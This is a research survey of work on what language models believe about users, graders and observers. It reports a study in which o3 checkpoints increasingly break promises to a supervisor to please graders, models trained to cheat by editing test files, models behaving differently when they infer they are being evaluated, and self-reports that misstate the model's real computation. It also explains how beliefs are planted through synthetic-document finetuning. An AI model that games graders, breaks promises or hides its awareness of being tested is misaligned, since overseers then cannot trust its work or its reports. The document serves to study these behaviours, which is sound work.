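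They also found that the directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a conversational manner were nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, which adds to the doubt. A detailed picture of the user should distinguish these traits, because patient people are not always well-meaning. The model seems to have something closer to a single scale from hostile to friendly.

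A better version would build the direction from pairs of conversations that end in the same request, but whose earlier messages make the user look like a nurse in one and a poisoner in the other. The researcher would also ask the steered model how harmful the request is, regardless of who sent it. If refusals fall but that rating stays the same, the model's belief about the user is a good explanation for the drop. If the rating falls too, the edit has changed what the model thinks of the request.

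### A person or a cue

Researchers often tell a model outright about an attribute of its user, which may not produce the same kind of impression the model forms in ordinary conversation. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on prompts that open with an explicit cue about the user. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.66 to 0.72 on such conversations, and their scores dropped less when they were tested on the explicit cues. The first probes had probably learned to recognize the opening sentence. Part of their drop may also come from a difference in labels, which were the stated attribute for the explicit prompts and the model's own judgment of the user for the natural conversations.

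Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, controlled the topic more closely by comparing matched conversations with and without an implicit demographic cue. In five models, they found an internal signal that tracked how much the recommendations changed, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing the signal could suppress the cue's influence, which shows that the models use it, and often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics. They could remove one attribute's influence and leave another's intact only for some models and attributes, which suggests that not every model represents each user attribute separately.

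A name or e-mail address gives a model less information about topic and style than a whole conversation does. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, found that when models including Claude Sonnet 5 infer that they are talking to a particular AI researcher or to someone at certain AI organizations, they can report less confidence about their own behavior, show less suspicion of potentially harmful requests, and reason more often. The effects vary between models and individuals. These effects look more like a response to a person than a change of style does. But a famous AI researcher's name also introduces AI research as a topic, so the comparison should include equally famous people from other fields and unknown employees of the same organizations.

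The most useful control keeps almost the same words and changes who is speaking. For the dose question, one prompt could read "I'm a worried parent, and a nurse told me the leaflet says 10 milligrams", and the other "I'm a nurse, and a worried parent told me the leaflet says 10 milligrams". If a "worried parent" direction is equally active in both, it represents the mention of a parent. If it is active only in the first, it represents who is asking, and steering along it is a fairer test of whether the imagined user affects the answer.

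### Teaching a model what graders want

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, studies models' beliefs about graders. A grader here is an automatic process that scores the model's output, and *reward-seeking* is the degree to which the model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Counting mentions of graders in reasoning traces can't measure this dependence.

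The simplest way to change what a model believes about its grader would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but the model may not believe the statement or may recognize the setup as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. This reasoning makes a reward-seeking model look loyal to its users.

The researchers instead used synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on invented documents that treat a chosen claim as true. They began with a description of a fictional world, such as one where graders give higher scores to Python code that uses list comprehensions, which build a list in one line. A language model extracted facts from the description and turned them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The model under study then learned to predict this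 text, as it had learned to predict other text in pre-training.

The documents describe what graders reward but never show an AI model complying. If they included such examples, the model could learn to write comprehensions by imitating them, even if the grader's preferences had no effect on it.

### Why one belief is not enough

If the model writes more comprehensions after this training, it may be doing so to please the grader. It may also have inferred that users like comprehensions, since somebody presumably had a reason to reward them. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. Or the model may write more comprehensions because it was just trained on millions of words about them.

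Belief transfer spoiled their early experiments. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European Union law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law and wrote comprehensions. When the documents conveyed only one belief, the model's behavior shifted by about the same amount whichever authority they described, so the test couldn't identify whom the model was trying to please.

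Their solution was to train two copies of the same model. One copy learns that the grader wants comprehensions and that a rival authority wants for-loops, which build a list one item at a time. The other copy learns the reverse. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, they define the grader gap as

grader gap = rate(G wants f, D wants not-f) − rate(G wants not-f, D wants f)

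G is the grader, D is the rival, f is the feature, and each rate is the share of answers that contain f. The numbers in this table are invented.

| What drives the model | Grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | Grader wants loops, users want comprehensions | Grader gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The grader's preference | 70% | 25% | 45 points |
| Having read a lot about comprehensions | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
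| The users' preference | 30% | 65% | −35 points |

Salience alone produces no gap, because comprehensions and loops come up equally often in both copies' documents. Belief transfer can't easily produce one either, since users want the opposite according to the documents. But a gap of zero could arise because the model gives no weight to either authority's preferences, weighs both equally, or failed to recall the documents while coding.

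For most of their analysis, the researchers convert each rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), before subtracting. The invented 70% and 25% become 0.85 and −1.10, a gap of 1.95. Log-odds make features with different starting rates easier to compare, because a style that already appears in 95% of programs can rise by only 5 percentage points. But they can exaggerate tiny changes near 0% or 100%, so the researchers repeated the main analysis with plain percentages and found the same trend.

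### The gap grows during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from o3's training on hard tasks, before any safety training. They used three neutral coding-style choices: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law served as a control because a model has little reason to think about it while coding. Combining the six pairs of authorities with three styles and two directions gave 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint.

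Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late checkpoint against all three alternatives. The researchers put the probability of an increase at 1.000 in each case. Pairs without the grader changed much less, which suggests that o3 didn't simply become more responsive to authority. There was still some change among these pairs, with a 0.980 probability that the gap between users and EU law had shifted toward users.

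Some tasks differed from the average. On short Python tasks, the grader clearly gained on every rival. On coding tasks combined with an ethical dilemma, the probability that the grader had gained on users was only 0.171, so the gap between them more likely shrank.

These probabilities also account only for chance in the sampled answers. Each rate comes from a single finetuned copy, and training another copy on different documents might give a different rate. The researchers checked this once, by training five copies of a smaller model with an earlier recipe. The rates fell between 82% and 86%, but any two copies shared more than four-fifths of their documents, so fully independent copies would probably differ more. This variation could account for small differences between checkpoints, but not large ones.

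The late checkpoint also mentioned the implanted preferences more often in its traces, so it might have recalled them better without giving graders more weight. To test this, the researchers kept only the answers whose traces recalled a preference correctly, and the gap still grew. Few answers passed this filter (at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's on each of ten tasks), and their traces may be unusual in other ways. A useful second check is to ask the model directly about the documents. All four checkpoints answered such questions about equally well, so the later ones hadn't simply learned more from the documents.

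### Promises to a supervisor

The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The test is a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain tool, and then can't finish the task without it.

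| Checkpoint | Promises broken: grader wants completion, leadership wants honesty | Promises broken: grader wants honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grows from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds, so different starting rates don't explain the increase. The Log Falsification scenario showed the same pattern.

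Some authority demands honesty in both conditions, so it is useful to compare the finetuned checkpoints with the untrained ones. The early checkpoint broke far fewer promises after finetuning, whether the leadership or the grader demanded honesty. The late checkpoint stayed near its original rate when the leadership demanded honesty and broke almost no promises when the grader did. So learning that graders reward completion did not make the late checkpoint less honest. It already behaved as if completion were rewarded, and only learning that the grader demands honesty changed that.

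In one trace, chosen by the researchers as an illustration, the late checkpoint writes that the leadership treats any broken promise as a failure. It then considers how a grader would mark the result, notes that the tests would fail, and decides to make the promise and break it. The grader is an imagined observer, and in this case the researchers can also show that behavior depends on the belief behind it. They haven't shown that this passage caused the broken promise, which would require the cutting and resampling tests.

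### Checking the method on models with known motives

Nobody knows in advance whom o3 is trying to please, so Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please either users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. For example, the model trained to please graders showed an 81-point gap in favor of graders over users in its choice between comprehensions and loops.

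On the other three evaluations, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The unmodified model already favored the grader, and the training to please users had been less effective than the other types of training. The trained model had still shifted toward users relative to the unmodified model. Changes in the gap between user and grader are therefore more reliable than its absolute size, because the starting point depends on the model and perhaps on how convincing each authority's documents are.

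For a more independent check, Højmark and colleagues used the same documents and settings with two models that Redwood Research had trained with rewards for passing coding tests. Both models had learned to cheat by editing the test files. For comprehensions on short Python tasks, the average gap over the three rivals was 33 points in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the cheating version. In Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points in the unmodified model and 15 in the cheating version.

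The documents never mention editing tests, so the cheating model must have learned something broader than how to edit them. The 53-point increase is also far larger than the differences between repeated finetuning runs. The result for Kimi is less certain, especially against users, where the gap grew only from 0 to 7 points. Redwood had independently judged that Kimi learned reward-seeking less strongly than the other model, but with only two models, the two rankings would agree half the time by chance.

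### What else the finetuning may change

The conclusions are about the original model, but the experiments test finetuned copies of it. In the honesty experiment, both kinds of documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises, so the documents can do more than transfer a preference. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty was enough to cause this. Subtracting one copy's results from the other's removes any change the two share, but the researchers didn't compare the original and finetuned models on a broad set of unrelated prompts.

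Comparing the two copies doesn't cancel out one change they share. Both were trained on about 10 million tokens about what graders like, which may lead them to consider graders in situations where the original model wouldn't have. Each copy would then follow its own version of the grader's preferences more often, widening the gap between them. The documents give the rival authority equal space, so this doesn't automatically favor the grader. But the gap still measures behavior after extensive training on both authorities, and the influence of graders' preferences on the original model could be quite different.

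The measured preference might also have more to do with coding than with graders. A grader is a more natural part of a programming task than the company's leadership is, so a model that has become a better programmer may think of graders more readily. The researchers suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely tied to code, but they haven't run that test. They think the coding explanation is less likely because the gap also grew on tasks that weren't routine programming.

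Even a large gap doesn't show that the model simulates a grader. The grader in these documents is a program, and the model may have learned little more than "single quotes score well", a rule it could follow without representing anyone who reads or judges the code. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as involving a representation of the grader, but their experiment measures only how sensitive behavior is to the belief.

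Adding a fact about what the grader can see would help distinguish a stored rule from reasoning about the grader. The documents could state that graders reward single quotes but never open files in a folder called "notes". A model with a stored rule would use single quotes everywhere, while one that works out what the grader sees would follow the style less strictly in that folder. The second result would show that the model uses more than a link between a style and a score, though it wouldn't prove that a simulated person exists.

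### Type hints as a sign of unstated awareness

The same kind of finetuning can give a model a harmless habit that reveals when it thinks it is being tested. For the simplest of its type-hint models, Hua's team trained Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B on documents in which evaluators prefer professional Python code with type hints and ordinary users prefer short, plain code. Type hints in the model's code can then indicate that it recognizes a test, whatever it writes in the trace.

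A small project at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used this to measure unstated awareness. When told in the prompt that it was being evaluated, the model used type hints in about 70% of its answers, compared with 12% when told it was in ordinary use. The original model used them 11% or 12% of the time under either prompt, so the difference comes from the implanted belief rather than a general tendency to write tidier code in tests.

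When the model reasoned before answering, nearly all of the extra type hints came with a written mention of the evaluation. When the prompt told it to write code immediately, it almost never mentioned the evaluation but still used type hints about 25% of the time, compared with 11% in ordinary use. So the model responded to the test even when it had no reasoning trace in which to mention it.

Removing mentions of the evaluation from the reasoning reduced type hints less than removing the reasoning entirely. The researcher resampled each answer that mentioned the evaluation up to 20 times, until the mention was gone. About half of the new answers still contained type hints, which would put the rate over all answers at roughly 40%, well above the 25% for answers without reasoning. Some of the influence therefore probably passes through reasoning that never names the test. For example, a trace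 might discuss "professional coding standards" because the model has recognized an evaluation.

The project's rough estimate divides the 40% into 10 points for the model's ordinary rate, 15 for awareness that needs no reasoning, and 15 for awareness that works through the reasoning without being mentioned there. This split assumes that awareness that needs no reasoning has an equally strong effect when the model does reason, which nobody has checked. Resampling until a mention disappears also favors some kinds of continuation over others, which could make the last figure too high or too low.

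A plain instruction worked surprisingly well compared with resampling. When the prompt allowed reasoning but told the model not to mention or think about whether it was being evaluated, little unstated awareness of the evaluation remained. The instruction may have changed what the model attended to from the start, whereas resampling only discards the traces that mention the test.

The numbers depend heavily on wording, and most other prompts that announced an evaluation produced far fewer type hints, although they differed little from the one that worked. The prompt also told the model about the evaluation, so the model didn't imagine the observer. To look for imagined observers, a researcher could give the same model coding requests that don't mention testing and check whether some reliably produce more type hints than they do in the original model. Any excess would suggest that the model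 had inferred a test, even if its trace contains no mention of one.

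## Comparing the model's account of its reasoning with the mechanism

The quickest way to look for an imagined figure is to ask the model about one. If a model answers 200 milligrams to the dose question and the researcher asks how it reached that answer, it might reply, "I pictured a pharmacist looking over my shoulder, so I checked the units." This reply is a self-report. It comes after the answer, so unlike the reasoning trace, it can't have affected the answer. The computation itself takes place in the activations, not in either text.

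The model could produce such a reply in several ways. It may draw on activations from its earlier work, which are still available as it writes. It may reread the conversation and infer what probably happened, as anyone else could. Or it may describe how people usually solve such problems, and human writing often mentions inner critics and imagined audiences. Lindsey (2025) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that training data includes demonstrations of introspection, which a model can imitate whether or not it is examining anything. We would therefore expect a model trained on human text to describe a pharmacist vividly, even if nothing like a pharmacist played a part in the computation.

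### Carrying the one

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic compared a model's account of how it reached an answer with the computation that produced the answer, using a case simple enough to check. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and reply in one word, so it wrote no reasoning trace. It answered 95, and the researchers traced which features inside the model had led to that answer.

The model added 36 and 59 using two methods at once. One estimated the total, treating the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60, and produced a value near 92. The other found the last digit, using a memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

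The "6 plus 9" feature in the last-digit route also helps the model predict the year in a journal citation from the volume number and the journal's founding date. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to do sums because training strengthened whatever internal steps produced the right next token. This process doesn't force the explanation to match the steps.

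The self-report is partly right, because both it and the traced mechanism include adding 6 and 9. The model may also have taken the question as a request for the standard method. The tracing technique captures only part of the computation, so it can't rule out some form of carrying. Still, someone relying on the self-report would not have suspected the estimate. The imagined pharmacist watching the model could be the same kind of conventional explanation.

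A trace can also misstate how the model got a number that it then uses to reach its answer. In another example, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't compute that cosine directly. Its trace gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5, but internally the model had obtained 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for that division made 0.8 less likely, and when the user suggested a different answer, the trace ended in that answer.

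### Whether a model admits using a hint

Tracing circuits like this takes a lot of work, so researchers more often plant an influence, usually a hint such as a professor's favored answer. When the model follows the hint, they check whether what it wrote mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2023, before the current generation of reasoning models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) includes such tests in a set of 13 evaluations of how much an observer can learn from a trace.

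A model may honestly leave a hint out of its account of its reasoning if the hint didn't change its answer. Suppose it chooses B in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 60 of 100 runs with it. If the hint never moved the model away from B, it changed the answer in 40 of those 60 runs, and the model would have chosen B anyway in the other 20. A perfectly honest model would then say that the hint decided its answer in about 67% of the runs where it chose B, so that is the best possible disclosure rate.

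OpenAI scores a monitor, usually another model, on how well it can tell whether the hint affected the answer. The score is the share of affected cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of unaffected cases that it doesn't flag, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. A monitor that flags 80% of affected cases and 10% of unaffected ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

In almost every evaluation setting, monitors did much better when they could read the trace than when they saw only the model's actions and final output. The most relevant exception for imagined figures is Scruples, which tests whether a trace reveals reasoning about sycophancy. The traces in that evaluation were very uninformative. Sycophancy depends on what the model thinks the user wants, so an imagined user may affect an answer without leaving much evidence in the trace.

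OpenAI then asked four reasoning models follow-up questions such as "Did you use the hint in a meaningful way to choose your answer?" The models reasoned again before replying, so the monitor had both a new trace and a self-report. The new trace helped the monitor more than the self-report alone. OpenAI concludes that models aren't forthcoming in their answers to users, though it calls these results preliminary. If you ask a model about an imagined grader, the reasoning behind its reply is therefore worth reading too.

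The follow-up question also mentions the hint, so the model can look for it in its earlier text. A second model with the same transcript might find it just as easily. To test whether a self-report draws on information that only the model can access, the researcher has to create an internal state that the text doesn't reveal.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey did this by steering Claude models with vectors for particular concepts. He sets four conditions for a self-report to count as introspective. It must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The state must influence the report internally, which excludes a model that infers the state from odd sentences it has written. The model must also register that it has the thought before reporting it.

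The last condition is the hardest to test. If steering makes a model likely to say "love" and it is asked what it is thinking about, it may begin with "I am thinking about" and end with "love" without having recognized anything. Lindsey therefore asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought, so it had to answer yes or no before naming the concept. He regards these answers as only indirect evidence of recognition.

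He got the vector for "bread" by recording the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into it, added the vector, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. Without an injection, the released Claude models he tested made no false claims of detection in 100 trials.

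The same vectors didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions, so the effect isn't a general tendency to agree. Random vectors worked only when they were much stronger, and then in 9 of 100 trials. The effect depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", an injection raised affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 responses suggested real awareness of it. A question without such an explanation may therefore miss most of what a model could report.

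Even a self-report with a real cause can contain invented details. In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to reply with an unrelated word such as "bread", then asked if it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he had injected the concept of bread beforehand, the model more often said it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for thinking of bread. A model that correctly reports an active "grader" direction could likewise invent the grader's personality, motives and opinion of the answer.

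Training also affects how models report their internal states. In Lindsey's tests, models without post-training made many false claims and showed no net ability to detect injections. Macar, Yang and colleagues likewise found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that detection was strongest when post-trained models spoke as an assistant. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to report injected concepts, including one it hadn't seen in training. Two models could therefore contain the same imagined observer and differ only in how readily they report it.

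### Noticing something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two open-weight models. The table gives the rate at the best layer for each measure, with a dash where Lindsey's headline figure doesn't separate detection from naming.

| Model | Claims to detect a thought | Also names the right concept | False alarms without injection |
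| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

Zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 10%, and zero in 100 with a rate of up to about 3%. The detection rates leave out garbled and off-topic responses, which strong steering often produces.

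Both models detected injections much more often than they could name the injected concept, and their wrong guesses had little relation to it. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess an ordinary, concrete word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 account of human introspection, in which people explain their own mental processes after the fact without having observed them.

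Other results support the separation between detecting an injection and naming its concept. When the researchers steered Qwen only until the end of the prompt, it detected injections almost as often as before, but at many layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct names also came later in the reply than wrong ones, in one condition after about 43 words rather than 12, which gave continued steering more time to push the model toward the word. When the concept word appeared out of place in the model's own earlier turn, naming improved more than detection. The models seem to have inferred the concept partly from text that anyone could read.

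Their controls also show how readily a steered model affirms strange claims. At one setting where detection seemed genuine, Qwen's replies affirmed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of its coherent replies affirmed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen detected its own injected thoughts more often than it affirmed either claim, but at many other layers it answered yes about as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself.

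If imagined figures work in the same way, a model might detect a disturbance and name whichever figure best fits the question, such as a grader after a conversation about AI safety or a kind companion in a therapy conversation. The researcher therefore needs to know which figure the model names by default when the injected direction is unrelated to people.

### Which internal states a model can report

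Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offer a possible reason why models can name some states and not others. They looked for directions in the activations that dispose a model to say a particular word, now or later. To find them, they measured how a small change to the activation h in layer ℓ at position t affects the final layer at that position and every later position t′. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

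J = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, t)

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token. The function norm rescales the activation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many prompts separates what an activation tends to make the model say in general from its effects in one context. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens. Typically about 25 of its directions are active at once, and they account for no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

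These few directions strongly influence what the model reports. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "soccer" just before the model said it. Swapping the soccer and rugby directions made the model say "rugby" instead. The researchers then took ordinary concept vectors of the kind Lindsey used and split each one into the part that lies along lens directions and the remainder. The lens part held only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new item among the model's top five words in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

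This might explain why the model is good at detecting an injected vector but poor at naming it. Most of the vector is material the model can't put into words, but that material could still be enough to seem unusual. The small lens part might be too weak to determine which word the model says, so the model defaults to "apple". Nobody appears to have tested this in Qwen or Llama. A test could inject each part separately and measure detection and naming for both.

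The link between the lens and verbal reports follows partly from the method, because the researchers selected directions for their effect on words. In their version of the injection experiment, the model named the injected concept in most trials. But they appear to have begun the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so the experiment tests whether the model can name an injected concept, not whether it can detect one. A direction that promotes "lightning" will naturally show its effect where the sentence needs a noun, much like "love" in Lindsey's example.

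Gurnee and colleagues' results on reasoning are less circular. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider without writing the word. Replacing the spider direction with the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, swapping the unwritten middle step produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answers themselves, so the spider direction wasn't simply encoding the answer 8.

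A concept that the model never writes can therefore affect its answer and be available for it to report. An imagined pharmacist could be such a concept. But the lens assigns directions to single tokens, so it may miss, or show only fragments of, figures that have no single token, such as a "worried parent" or "somebody who will check this later".

Independent checking of Anthropic's study has only begun. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, after several rounds of exchanges with Lindsey. Anthropic was still revising its paper during those exchanges, partly in response to their questions. *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

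### A test for a reported observer or companion

Suppose a model writes that a grader seemed to be watching, or that a companion was helping it think. A researcher can test whether an internal state leads to such statements by adding a "grader" direction while the model works on the dose question. The steering should stop before the follow-up question so that it doesn't directly push the word "grader" into the reply. For comparison, other runs should use a "pharmacist" direction, a random direction that disturbs the model about as much, or no steering.

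The researcher's first question should be open and should not mention a grader, for example "What, if anything, influenced your answer?" Open questions may reveal little, so in a second set of runs the researcher can ask the model to choose from a randomly ordered list, such as parent, pharmacist, grader, companion and nobody. The list doesn't single out the grader, and the unsteered runs show which option the model chooses by default.

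The model may also be answering by rereading something it wrote about grading in its trace. To measure this, the researcher gives each transcript to an unsteered copy of the model and asks it to choose from the same list. Using the same model matters because a weaker reader could miss clues that the original would notice. A different model is a useful second reader because it shows how much any outsider could infer. Lindsey favors a definition by Song and colleagues that requires introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with equally little computation.

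The results might look like this, with invented numbers and 300 runs per row.

| Direction added | Steered model chooses "grader" | Unsteered reader chooses "grader" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4% | 4% |
| Random | 12% | 6% |
| Pharmacist | 10% | 5% |
| Grader | 40% | 15% |

Compared with a random direction, the grader direction raises the steered model's choice of "grader" by 28 points. It raises the reader's choice of "grader" by 9 points, which is the part of the effect that the reader could infer from the text. The remaining 19 points, with a margin of error of about 8, come from something the reader couldn't see. If the reader's choice had also risen by 28 points, the direction would still have caused the self-reports, but only by changing what the model wrote.

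The low figure for the pharmacist direction is also important because if that direction had led the model to choose "grader" 40% of the time too, the model would be detecting some kind of disturbance and attributing it to a grader.

This version of the test uses an artificial state, and Lindsey notes that models never encounter injected concepts in training. A second version uses questions after which the unsteered model often reports that it imagined a grader. The researcher removes the grader direction while the model answers these questions, then asks again about its reasoning. If such reports fall from 30% to 8%, while removing a random direction leaves them at 29%, the naturally occurring state contributes to them. If the rate doesn't change, the model may be giving a conventional account of its reasoning, or the researcher may have removed the wrong direction.

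### Reports that are true and still mislead

A positive result would show that a state influences what the model says about itself, but not that the state influenced the answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model then said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was also active in the lens during that task, so the model could have reported it truthfully even though changing it had no effect on the language it wrote.

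An imagined grader could likewise be active and reportable while the dose depends on something else. The researcher therefore needs to record both the self-report and the dose in every steered run. If steering along the grader direction changes the self-report but not the dose, the self-report may accurately describe a state that didn't affect the dose. If both change, a single state could still be causing each change separately.

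The question can also create the state that the model then reports. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 continued text with a fixed line width, which requires tracking the number of characters per line. No numbers appeared in the lens during this task. When a question about the line length came before the same text, numbers appeared while the model was reading, and changing them changed its answer. To help rule this out, a tester can record the activations before asking about an observer and check whether the grader direction was already active.

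A model's silence is equally hard to interpret, because it may not write down a suspicion that affects its answers. Gurnee and colleagues found that words such as "fake" and "fictional" were sometimes active inside the model during safety evaluations, and that suppressing them could bring out hidden malicious behavior.

None of these tests can show that a model contains a conscious being. Injecting the "bread" direction can make a model report bread when there is none, and a model could likewise report experiences it doesn't have. Such reports do depend on internal states. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active lens directions, three Claude models described their own stream of consciousness in flatter, more mechanical language. The same happened when the models described how a person feels on opening a letter from someone they haven't heard from in years. So the suppressed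 directions support writing about experience in general, whether the model's own or an imagined person's. *J-Space* concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.
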